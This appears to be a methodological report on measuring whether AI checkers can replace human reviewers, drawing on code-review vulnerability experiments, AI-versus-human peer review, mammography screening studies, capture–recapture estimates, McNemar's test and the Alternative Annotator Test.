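*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a UC Berkeley dissertation, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 people to search a web application for security vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven known vulnerabilities. Overall performance was poor and varied significantly between reviewers, but it did not correlate with experience or education. With only 30 reviewers, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

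Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent difference in skill may therefore have come from how readily people flagged possible vulnerabilities. An evaluator who picks the "expert" by counting real vulnerabilities found may be picking the reviewer who flags the most.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran a larger experiment with 146 participants. Each reviewed one change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers had planted one of two vulnerabilities in the change, but at first they didn't tell participants that the experiment was about security.

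One vulnerability was an SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which a program puts a user's input directly into a database command, letting an attacker add their own commands. The other was a missing range check on a number, which let a user gain an advantage by entering a negative one. After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

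| Planted vulnerability | Reviewers | Found it unprompted | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The same kind of reviewer could thus have a miss rate of 35% or 79%, depending on the vulnerability. The change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found.

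Reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code significantly predicted who found the vulnerability, but years of professional experience did not. After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it. Some of what a security specialist adds may therefore come from looking for security problems at all, which an ordinary reviewer could also do if asked.

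A company can't use these numbers as its baseline without adjustment. The participants were volunteers, recruited mostly through web forums, social media and the researchers' contacts, and they reviewed unfamiliar code. Fewer than a third of the 472 people who opened the experiment's first page ended up in the results, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious than most. Each participant also saw only one vulnerability. If 65% of reviewers find a vulnerability, each reviewer might have a 65% chance of finding it, or 65% might always find it while the rest never do. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by giving each reviewer many vulnerabilities to find.

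The predictors of success also seem to depend on the fault, so a developer who is an expert on one kind can be a typical reviewer on another. *Less is More* (2022), a later experiment, used two other vulnerabilities. One was the use of MD5, an outdated way of scrambling data that attackers can break. Every measure of security practice was related to finding it, including experience of security incidents and responsibility for security at work. For the other flaw, only the habit of considering security while coding was significantly related to success.

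Feedback may partly explain the contrast with radiology. Screening staff eventually learn which women had cancer, so radiologists can review images they misjudged. A developer who approves a faulty change may never hear about it, especially as few organisations track the faults that reviewers miss. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who needs an expert baseline for code should choose people by their performance on changes with known faults. If that isn't possible, regular practice with the relevant kind of fault is a better criterion than seniority.

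### AI against well-paid peer reviewers

Some researchers choose the strongest human baseline they can find. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with people at peer review, in which researchers comment on a colleague's paper before publication. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before journal submission.

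Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and often rushed. rapidPeer has specialists in the field choose its reviewers, pays the reviewers well, and tells them that good reviews will probably lead to more work. It asks them to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high, and former journal editors said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

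The comparison covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews, because ten papers had two reviews each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the paper and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

Another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then compared the AI review with the human one. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the model ranked each pair overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources, and scored each review from 0 to 10. It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times.

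The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and in the other two the model's preference changed with the order. King and Worthington report that in the separate areas, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs. Three former journal editors judged a random sample of 10 pairs without knowing that one review in each was AI-written. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

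King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. They counted 57 of 1,039 assessments in the AI reviews as wrong (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). Of the AI reviews, they checked only those produced without web access.

An AI judge may prefer AI writing, an objection King and Worthington anticipated. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the human reviews were rewritten in the AI's style, and when only reviews of similar length were compared. The editors also preferred the AI reviews, but they had not read the papers. They could see which review looked more thorough and useful, but not always which one was right. When GPT-5.5 had the full paper, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

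Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also objects that almost all the papers were quantitative, that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects, and that an AI generated the areas on which the reviews were scored, without a check against areas that people would have chosen. Dolan, however, describes the areas as rapidPeer's own. The objection about the areas also doesn't affect the overall rankings, which the AI won too.

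A more serious problem when judging a checker is that the scoring doesn't include a miss rate. The 5.5% and 15.9% show how often the reviewers' claims were wrong, but nobody knew how many faults the papers contained, so nobody could count the ones each review missed. A reviewer can make twenty accurate, helpful comments and still miss the error that invalidates the paper's conclusion. To measure misses, the researchers would have needed papers with known errors, such as planted ones.

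Turner cites the psychologist and journal editor Paul Bloom, who argues that AI should be compared with the median reviewer, because that is the available alternative. For feedback to authors, King and Worthington's result seems to more than meet this standard, since rapidPeer's reviewers were better than the median. But rapidPeer told them to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper suited a particular journal. The experiment therefore didn't test how well AI helps journals decide what to publish, which is also part of a reviewer's job. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, a conflict of interest that he and Worthington disclosed, although the result is hardly favorable to the service.

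Comparisons with ordinary journal reviews have given mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. AI beat excellent reviewers at rapidPeer, but that doesn't mean it will beat typical reviewers everywhere. The AI models, instructions and scoring differed across these comparisons.

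People had written the papers, so none of this was AI self-checking. An AI that reviews people's work better than experts do could still overlook its own mistakes.

### How the definition of an expert moves the bar

"Expert performance" can mean the average expert, the best of several experts, or several experts working together. These definitions set very different standards.

*TasteVal*, the test of judgement in experimental research, uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. It measures how much computing time a participant's experiments need to reach a given result, so a score of 2 means matching the baseline result with half the computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Because the baseline is so demanding, this is strong evidence that Opus 5.5 would also beat the average of the people tested.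 A score of 0.9 would have fallen short of the best attempt but might still have been better than a typical expert's.

The effect of taking the best attempt is easy to calculate. Suppose experts' scores on a task follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If two experts attempt it independently, the better score averages

60 + 10/√π ≈ 65.6

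The bar rises further with more attempts. The last column below shows how often an AI would outscore all the humans if its scores followed the same distribution as theirs.

| Human attempts | Average best score | Chance that an equally good AI comes top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 33% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 17% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 9% |

An AI that averages 63% would therefore score above the average expert but below the better of two experts. If some tasks have two human attempts and others have four, using the best attempt as the baseline also sets a higher standard on the tasks with four, only because they had more attempts.

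*CMU Paper Reviewer*, a site about an AI system that reviews scientific papers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. If each paper had three human reviewers, the same arithmetic implies that an equally good AI would rank first on only 25% of papers, ignoring ties. A figure of 48.6%, though below half, would then suggest that the AI was better than the typical reviewer.

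The best of several scores also includes luck. Suppose half the variance in the experts' scores reflects lasting skill and half reflects how well they happened to do that day. The better of two experts scores 65.6% on average, but an organisation that hired that expert could expect an average of only about 62.8% on a new set of similar tasks, because good luck doesn't carry over.

When several people check the same work, an organisation can rarely tell whose attempt was best. In *TasteVal*, each attempt gets a score, so the best one is clear. But when two people review a change to a program, nobody knows at the time which of them has missed something. The organisation can instead act on everything that either of them finds. If each reviewer finds 60% of the faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same 16% (40% of 40%), so together they find 84%.

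That is a much higher bar than 65.6%, even though both figures are for "two experts". But pooling the experts' findings also pools their false alarms.

In practice, the gain from pooling is usually smaller because some faults are hard for everyone. The results from Braz and colleagues allow an estimate. If a company picked two of their participants at random, the chance that at least one would find the flaw unprompted is about 88% for the SQL injection but only 38% for the unchecked number. With equal numbers of both flaws, one reviewer would find 43% of them on average, and two would find 63%. A calculation that ignored the difference in difficulty would give 68% for two.

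The best attempt is a reasonable baseline for claiming that an AI has surpassed the best people available. The pooled findings are the right baseline if the AI would replace two reviewers who work independently. The average is enough if the AI would replace a single reviewer, and an AI that fails to match the best of ten people may still be a clear improvement.

### Why the spread matters

Whichever baseline an evaluator chooses, the average alone doesn't show how much people differ. In the example with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, an AI that scores 63% outscores about 62% of the experts. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would outscore about 93% of them. The evaluator should publish each person's score, or at least the range, and say where the AI's score falls.

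If an organisation assigns work at random and plans to replace either all its reviewers or none, only their average miss rate affects how many faults get through. The spread in miss rates matters when the organisation can choose whom to replace. Suppose a team has ten reviewers with equal workloads. Five miss 20% of faults and five miss 40%, for an average of 30%, and the AI misses 27%.

| Arrangement | Overall miss rate |
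|---|---|
| Keep all ten reviewers | 30% |
| Replace all ten with the AI | 27% |
| Replace only the five weaker reviewers | 23.5% |

Comparing the AI with the average reviewer would favour replacing everyone. That would improve on the current check but lose the better half of the team, much as the Danish programme would have lost accuracy by replacing its second readers.

To do this, the organisation needs to know who its better reviewers are, which takes more data than most teams have. Suppose a reviewer whose true miss rate is 30% has looked at 20 faulty changes. The measured miss rate has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily come out at 15% or 45% by chance. Even if everyone on a team is equally good, a small sample will make some reviewers look excellent and others poor. A manager who replaced those who looked poor would then do no better than one who replaced reviewers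 at random.

Small groups of experts cause a similar problem. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average extends about 12 points either way with five experts and about 4 points with 30. But good experts are expensive. Each human attempt in *TasteVal* cost an average of $9,123, including computing time, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. An evaluator who can afford only a few experts should not treat an AI's lead of a few points over them as proof of expert-level checking.

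## Measuring human reviewers on equal terms with the AI

After choosing the reviewers, an evaluator has to test them and the AI on the same items, and has to know which items are faulty. Many tests of AI include no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, found that 146 papers gave one and 305 did not. Where a baseline does exist, it may reflect how researchers tested people as much as how well people do the job.

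### Establishing which items are faulty

The most direct method is to plant errors in sound work and count how many each checker finds. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found no more than about three of the nine.

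Planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code that describes computer chips. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%), which language models had introduced while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs (1.8%). This is probably because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that looks right throughout.

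*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), an evaluation of five models as code reviewers, reports a much larger gap. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when the test included only real bugs. Precision also depends on how common faults are, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

Easy errors distort the comparison only if planting them helps one side more than the other. It could help the AI more, because inserted code can leave traces that a model might learn to spot, such as a sudden change of style, according to *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a test of how well models find security flaws. That test also treated the original code as sound, so a model that found a real flaw in it was penalised for a false alarm. An organisation can reduce both problems by reusing real faults that it discovered after release, in the code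 where they first occurred.

Evaluators can also wait for later outcomes, such as a cancer diagnosed a year after a clear mammogram or a bug that customers report. But this takes time, and some of the faults it reveals were not visible when the checker looked. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one due. They judged that 8 were clear misses and 19 had shown no sign of cancer, with the rest in between.

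A measured miss rate can depend heavily on how long researchers keep counting cancers after screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on mammograms from 115,973 British women. The system caught 91.3% of the cancers that the screening programme had found at the time. When the researchers included cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months, it caught 54.1% and the first radiologist caught 43.7%. Comparing the AI's 91.3% with the radiologist's 43.7% would make the AI's lead look more than four times as large as it was. Of six studies reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two counted only cancers found at screening, and four also counted interval cancers from the following 12 or 24 months.

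Expert adjudication, in which specialists closely examine each item to decide whether it is faulty, is quicker than waiting to see what happens. But experts can share the reviewers' blind spots, and what they know about a case affects their verdict. In a pilot study cited in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, reviewers who knew that a cancer had followed judged more of the earlier mammograms positive than reviewers who saw them in routine work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether reviewers had this knowledge. Adjudicators should therefore not know what happened later, or whether a person or the AI flagged the item.

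Automated adjudication needs checking too. *RTLReviewBench* used simulations to determine which chip designs were faulty. Most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source until the researchers audited the simulations and found that this apparent weakness came from errors in the reference standard. For many text labels, none of these methods gives a clear answer, so evaluators have to compare annotators without a reference standard.

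### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between the faults that different reviewers find to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, they infer that they marked about half the population the first time.

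For reviewers, the equivalent is to have two people check the same work independently. If the first finds *n*₁ faults, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose two reviewers each find 24 faults, and 18 of these are the same. The estimated total is 24 × 24 / 18 = 32 faults. Together the reviewers have found 30 distinct faults, so about 2 remain, and each reviewer appears to have missed 25% of the total.

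The formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If some faults are hard for everyone, the estimate is too low. Suppose the work contains 40 faults, 20 easy ones that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding and 20 hard ones with a 30% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 18 + 6 = 24 faults, and both find 16.2 + 1.8 = 18 of the same faults. These are the same counts as before, but 10 faults remain unfound rather than 2, and each reviewer's true miss rate is 40%.

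*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested this method using NASA software professionals' inspections of documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) had also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults when its assumptions fail.

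An evaluator with two or three reviewers should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. Two copies of the same AI model would be a particularly bad pair, because if they miss the same faults, their findings overlap heavily and the work seems to have almost no undiscovered faults.

### When people's decisions set the standard

A reference standard favours people if their decisions determine which items get investigated. Suppose that people and the AI each flag 70 of 100 faulty items, and that 50 of the items they flag are the same. If the organisation investigates only what people flagged, it learns of 70 faults. People appear to have missed none of these and the AI appears to have missed 20, or 29%, although the two checkers are equally good. The 20 faults that only the AI caught also count as false alarms.

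Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, traces the medical work on it to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Machine-learning researchers have studied a closely related problem under the name "selective labels" since 2017.

Mammography shows how much measuring humans and AI on equal terms can matter. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared AI with the first radiologist on the Danish mammograms that Elhakim and colleagues later used to simulate replacing a reader. As in that simulation, a woman whom only the AI flagged had no further tests, so a cancer that only the AI spotted could go uncounted. The table shows the AI's results at the threshold used in the later simulation.

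| Cancers counted | Caught by the first radiologist | Caught by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found through screening (1,475) | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Interval cancers (558) | 7.0% | 21.0% |
| Both groups (2,033) | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Both groups, plus cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later | 31.5% | 35.1% |

The first row favours radiologists because it includes only cancers in women they recalled, while the second favours the AI because it includes only cancers the radiologists' screening missed. With both groups combined, the difference is small and could easily be chance (p = 0.43). In the last row the AI is clearly ahead, even though it flagged almost the same share of healthy women as the radiologists did. But this row isn't a perfect standard either, because some of the later cancers may not have existed when the women had their mammograms.

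To avoid the bias, an evaluator should investigate every item that either side flags. In the example with 100 faulty items, this would reveal 90 faults, of which people and the AI would each have missed 20, or 22%. The true miss rate is 30% for each, because both also missed the other 10 faults, but the comparison would be fair. Investigating a random sample of the items that both passed would help to estimate how many faults both missed.

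The same bias arises in code review when an evaluator scores an AI against the comments that human reviewers left. Any real bug that the AI reports but the reviewers missed then counts as a false alarm.

### Information, tools, time and instructions

*TasteVal* gave human experts the same limits on time and computing power as the AI, and the same coding assistant to carry out their experiments. The experts could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results, because the test was meant to measure judgement.

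Identical conditions suit a test of ability, but a test used to decide whether to drop a check should give each side what it would have at work. If reviewers can normally run the program, read earlier changes and ask the author questions, a test that shows them only the changed lines will underestimate how well the human check works. Likewise, the AI should keep the tools it would have in actual use.

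Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, show why the information available to reviewers matters. Two earlier studies had found that readers caught more cancers in the clinic than in tests. Soh and colleagues suggest this was because readers in the clinic had extra help, such as ultrasound images or software that marked suspicious areas. In their own study, ten expert readers re-read mammograms they had previously judged at work. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the old and new decisions was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had each woman's earlier mammograms, and 0.69 when they did not. Five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, so perfect agreement was unlikely.

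Instructions can matter even more. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a warning helped some reviewers find a vulnerability they had overlooked. An AI prompted to look for security flaws already has much of the benefit of that warning. If human reviewers would in practice get only a general request to review the change, the comparison should include this difference, but the organisation should also consider giving them better instructions.

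The evaluator should also record how long reviews take in practice, then allow about that long in the test. If a reviewer spends an hour on a change that normally gets ten minutes, the test measures a kind of review that the organisation doesn't normally do.

### How people behave in a study

People may also check differently when they know they are being tested, or when faults are more common than usual. Evans and colleagues studied this by slipping 100 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. The extra cases raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the share was 50%.

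The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% at work, although that difference could be due to chance.

An AI that missed 20% of these cancers would have done worse than the radiologists did in the laboratory but better than the same radiologists did at work. The second comparison is the relevant one when deciding whether to replace people's everyday work.

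The experiment changed both the setting and the share of cancers, so it can't show how much each contributed. But rarity alone is enough to raise the miss rate in simple searches. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

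This is partly because people flag things more readily when faults are common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. The radiologists missed 19% of the cancers, compared with 39% in the original screening, but wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2% originally. Some of the difference may be because they were not the original radiologists and lacked earlier images and medical histories.

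A test with many faults can therefore make people's miss rate look too good and their false-alarm rate too bad. It changes only the human error rates, because an AI with a fixed threshold doesn't change its behaviour when faults become more common. People can also perform worse overall in a study than in their normal work. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine radiologists' readings in the clinic with their laboratory readings of the same kind of material, and found that they performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another.

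The best way to measure human reviewers is the method Evans and colleagues used, which mixes known cases into real work. A software team could do this with its reviewers' general consent, as long as it removes each planted fault before release. It has to plant the faults slowly, because frequent targets can change how people review. In a simulated screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding many fake targets helped people find more of the real ones but almost tripled false alarms. If a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them faulty, planting five more a month would raise the share of faulty changes only from 5% to about 5.5%. At that rate, collecting results on 100 planted faults would take 20 months.

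### What a human baseline should report

Published human baselines often leave out the details needed to judge such effects. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) call for more rigorous and transparent baselines. They drew on research into measurement and AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, running and reporting baselines, then turned it into a checklist and used it to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often describe models as "super-human".

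*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites that work for several recurring problems, including samples that are too small and human tests that researchers shorten to save money. It sets out what AI developers should report about tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The standard covers reporting, not the quality of the tests, but its rules for human baselines also suit comparisons of human and AI checkers.

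| | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment, and any bias it may have caused |
| Results | Summary statistics, such as the average score | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, and time spent on a typical question |

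Developers who give no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three contained some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that if people in a baseline lack time, tools or motivation, their scores will be too low and the AI will look more dangerous than it is. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that mistake leads to extra caution, but it leads to less caution when an organisation is deciding whether to drop a human check, because it makes the AI look like an adequate replacement. A report comparing checkers should therefore also state how the evaluator determined which items were faulty, what share of items were faulty,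 and whether reviewers knew they were being tested.

### Testing a ten-point lead

Even in a fair test, either the human reviewers or the AI can lead by chance. Suppose a team plants 100 defects. The human reviewers miss 40 and the AI misses 30, and both totals include 15 defects that both miss.

| | AI found | AI missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| People missed | 25 | 15 | 40 |
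| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 95% confidence interval for the human reviewers' miss rate runs from about 31% to 50%, and the AI's from about 22% to 40%. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because the reviewers and the AI checked the same defects. The evaluator should compare their results defect by defect.

McNemar's test does this by ignoring the 60 defects on which people and the AI had the same result. Of the other 40, people alone missed 25 and the AI alone missed 15. If the two were equally good, each of these defects would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

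(25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5

which gives a p-value of about 0.11. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.15. Either way, chance could plausibly have produced the lead.

The confidence interval for the difference conveys more than the p-value. Its standard error is

√(25 + 15 − (25 − 15)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.062

so the interval runs from the AI missing about 2 percentage points more than people to its missing about 22 points fewer. The team can't yet say that the AI is better, though the result would establish non-inferiority if it had fixed a margin of, say, 5 points in advance.

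The p-value depends on how many defects both sides missed, even when the miss rates stay the same. If people and the AI had missed the same 28 defects, people would have missed another 12 and the AI another 2. The AI's lead would still be ten points, but the p-value would be about 0.01. Readers therefore can't run the right test if a report gives only the two miss rates.

With 100 defects, the team had about a 35% chance of confirming a true ten-point lead at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, it would need about 310 defects, if the two sides still disagreed on 40% of them. Confirming a five-point lead would take about 1,250, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

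When faults are rare, collecting enough real ones takes a lot of work. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a comparison within 5 points needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening for each group of women studied, which means examining roughly 10,000 to 15,000 women. Software teams can plant defects instead, but they also need enough defect-free changes to compare false alarms.

More defects don't make up for too few reviewers. If one person checked all 100 defects, the confidence interval covers only the difference between that person and the AI, and a colleague might have missed 20 or 60. If ten people check the same 100 defects, the 1,000 results aren't independent, because the hard defects are hard for most of them. The team should spread the defects over many of its typical reviewers and use an analysis that accounts for differences among both reviewers and defects.

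## Comparing annotators when no correct answers are known

For labels such as whether a post is abusive, the only evidence of the right answer is what people say, so evaluators use agreement in place of accuracy. If independent annotators usually give the same label, the evaluator assumes they are responding to something real in the text. An AI that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other looks like an adequate replacement. When the AI checks its own work, the label to compare with the annotators' is the one it gives after that check.

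Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each mark 10% of posts as abusive at random, they still agree on 82% of posts (0.9² + 0.1²). Many researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If the two annotators agreed on 91% of posts, they would disagree half as often as expected by chance, and alpha would be 0.5.

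### The Alternative Annotator Test

An evaluator could require an AI to match the majority label on, say, 80% of items. But people also disagree with the majority, and on a hard task few of them might reach 80%. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the AI with each person in turn. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

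1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, score that person by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. Score the AI in the same way.
3. Calculate two advantage probabilities. The AI's is the share of items on which it scored at least as high as the person, and the person's is the share on which they scored at least as high as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, epsilon (ε), from the person's probability, because the AI is cheaper.
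5. Test whether the AI's probability is significantly higher than the reduced figure. If so, the AI wins against that person.
6. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests.
7. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the AI wins against. The AI passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose annotators A and B and the AI mark a post as abusive, and annotator C does not. With A left out, A and the AI both match B but not C, so they tie. With C left out, the AI matches both remaining annotators and C matches neither, so the AI scores higher.

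### A worked test

Suppose the AI and annotator A tie on 72 of 100 items, the AI is ahead on 16, and A is ahead on 12. The AI's advantage probability is then 0.88 and A's is 0.84. These add up to more than 1 because each tie counts toward both.

The test gives each item a value of +1 if A was ahead, −1 if the AI was ahead, and 0 for a tie. The average is −0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.530. With an allowance of 0.1, the test statistic is

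t = (−0.04 − 0.1) / (0.530 / √100) ≈ −2.64

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.005. Without the allowance, t would be only −0.75 and the p-value about 0.23. A win is therefore a non-inferiority result, with epsilon as the margin.

Each extra annotator gives the AI another chance to win by luck. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With three annotators and the usual 5% target for false wins, the limits are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If the p-values are 0.005, 0.015 and 0.20, the AI wins against two of the three annotators and passes with a winning rate of 0.67. If the second p-value were 0.03, the AI would win against only one and fail, even though 0.03 would be significant in a single test.

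### Choosing the allowance

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues recommend an epsilon of 0.1 for crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks), 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students or trained workers, and 0.2 for experts. Epsilon is higher for experts because they are more expensive, so replacing them saves more money. They recommend a smaller epsilon when annotators agree poorly.

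This gives the AI the most leeway against the best annotators. With an epsilon of 0.2 and enough items, an AI can pass even if experts are ahead of it on 30% of items and it is ahead of them on only 15%. That may be reasonable for a research team that could not otherwise afford to label its data. It is harder to defend when an organisation is dropping an expert check, because an expert's fee is a poor guide to the harm a wrong label does. Calderon and colleagues accept any epsilon that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one possible justification. An organisation should set epsilon according to those consequences before it sees the results.

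The choice of epsilon can decide whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied epsilon for four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when epsilon was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. In the worked test, an epsilon of 0.05 would raise the p-value to about 0.046, which is above all three limits.

### How a poor checker can pass

The basic test is unsafe for judging checkers when faults are rare. Suppose three people check 100 items and all flag the same five, while the AI flags nothing. The AI ties with each person on 95 items and loses on five, so its advantage probability is 0.95 and theirs is 1. With an epsilon of 0.1, t is about −2.28 and the p-value is about 0.012 for each person. All three results remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the AI passes with a winning rate of 1 despite missing every fault.

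Calderon and colleagues noticed this weakness in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources. People gave the top score 89% of the time, so a model that always gave it would pass. They therefore weight each item by the rarity of its majority label. In the example with five faults, this lowers the AI's advantage probability to 0.5 while the people's stays at 1, and the AI fails. Anyone using the test on a checker should apply this weighting and also report how many items the AI missed among those that people flagged.

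An AI can also pass because the annotators are poor. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak annotators on purpose. They ask researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed. The same risk affects the single-expert version of their test, which checks whether the AI or non-experts match the expert's labels more closely.

Another way to pass is to try many models and prompts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But each criterion was tested with about 56 combinations, and only 42% of the 5,787 tests were passed. That rate is too high for luck to explain most of the passes, but an organisation that picks a combination because it passed should test it again on new items.

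### Results from 2025 and 2026

The original results are now mostly of historical interest. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of them with plain instructions, and on nine when some prompts included examples. Within the dataset of skin-lesion images, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape features such as asymmetry.

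The test works badly when many people each label only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs of texts each. That was too few for a meaningful test against any one person, so the paper had to report the average advantage probability instead of the winning rate.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, avoids this problem by comparing panels rather than individuals. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and, for each item, a few human labels. It then replaces one of those labels with the AI's and calculates how much alpha changes. The AI passes if it is unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. For instance, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

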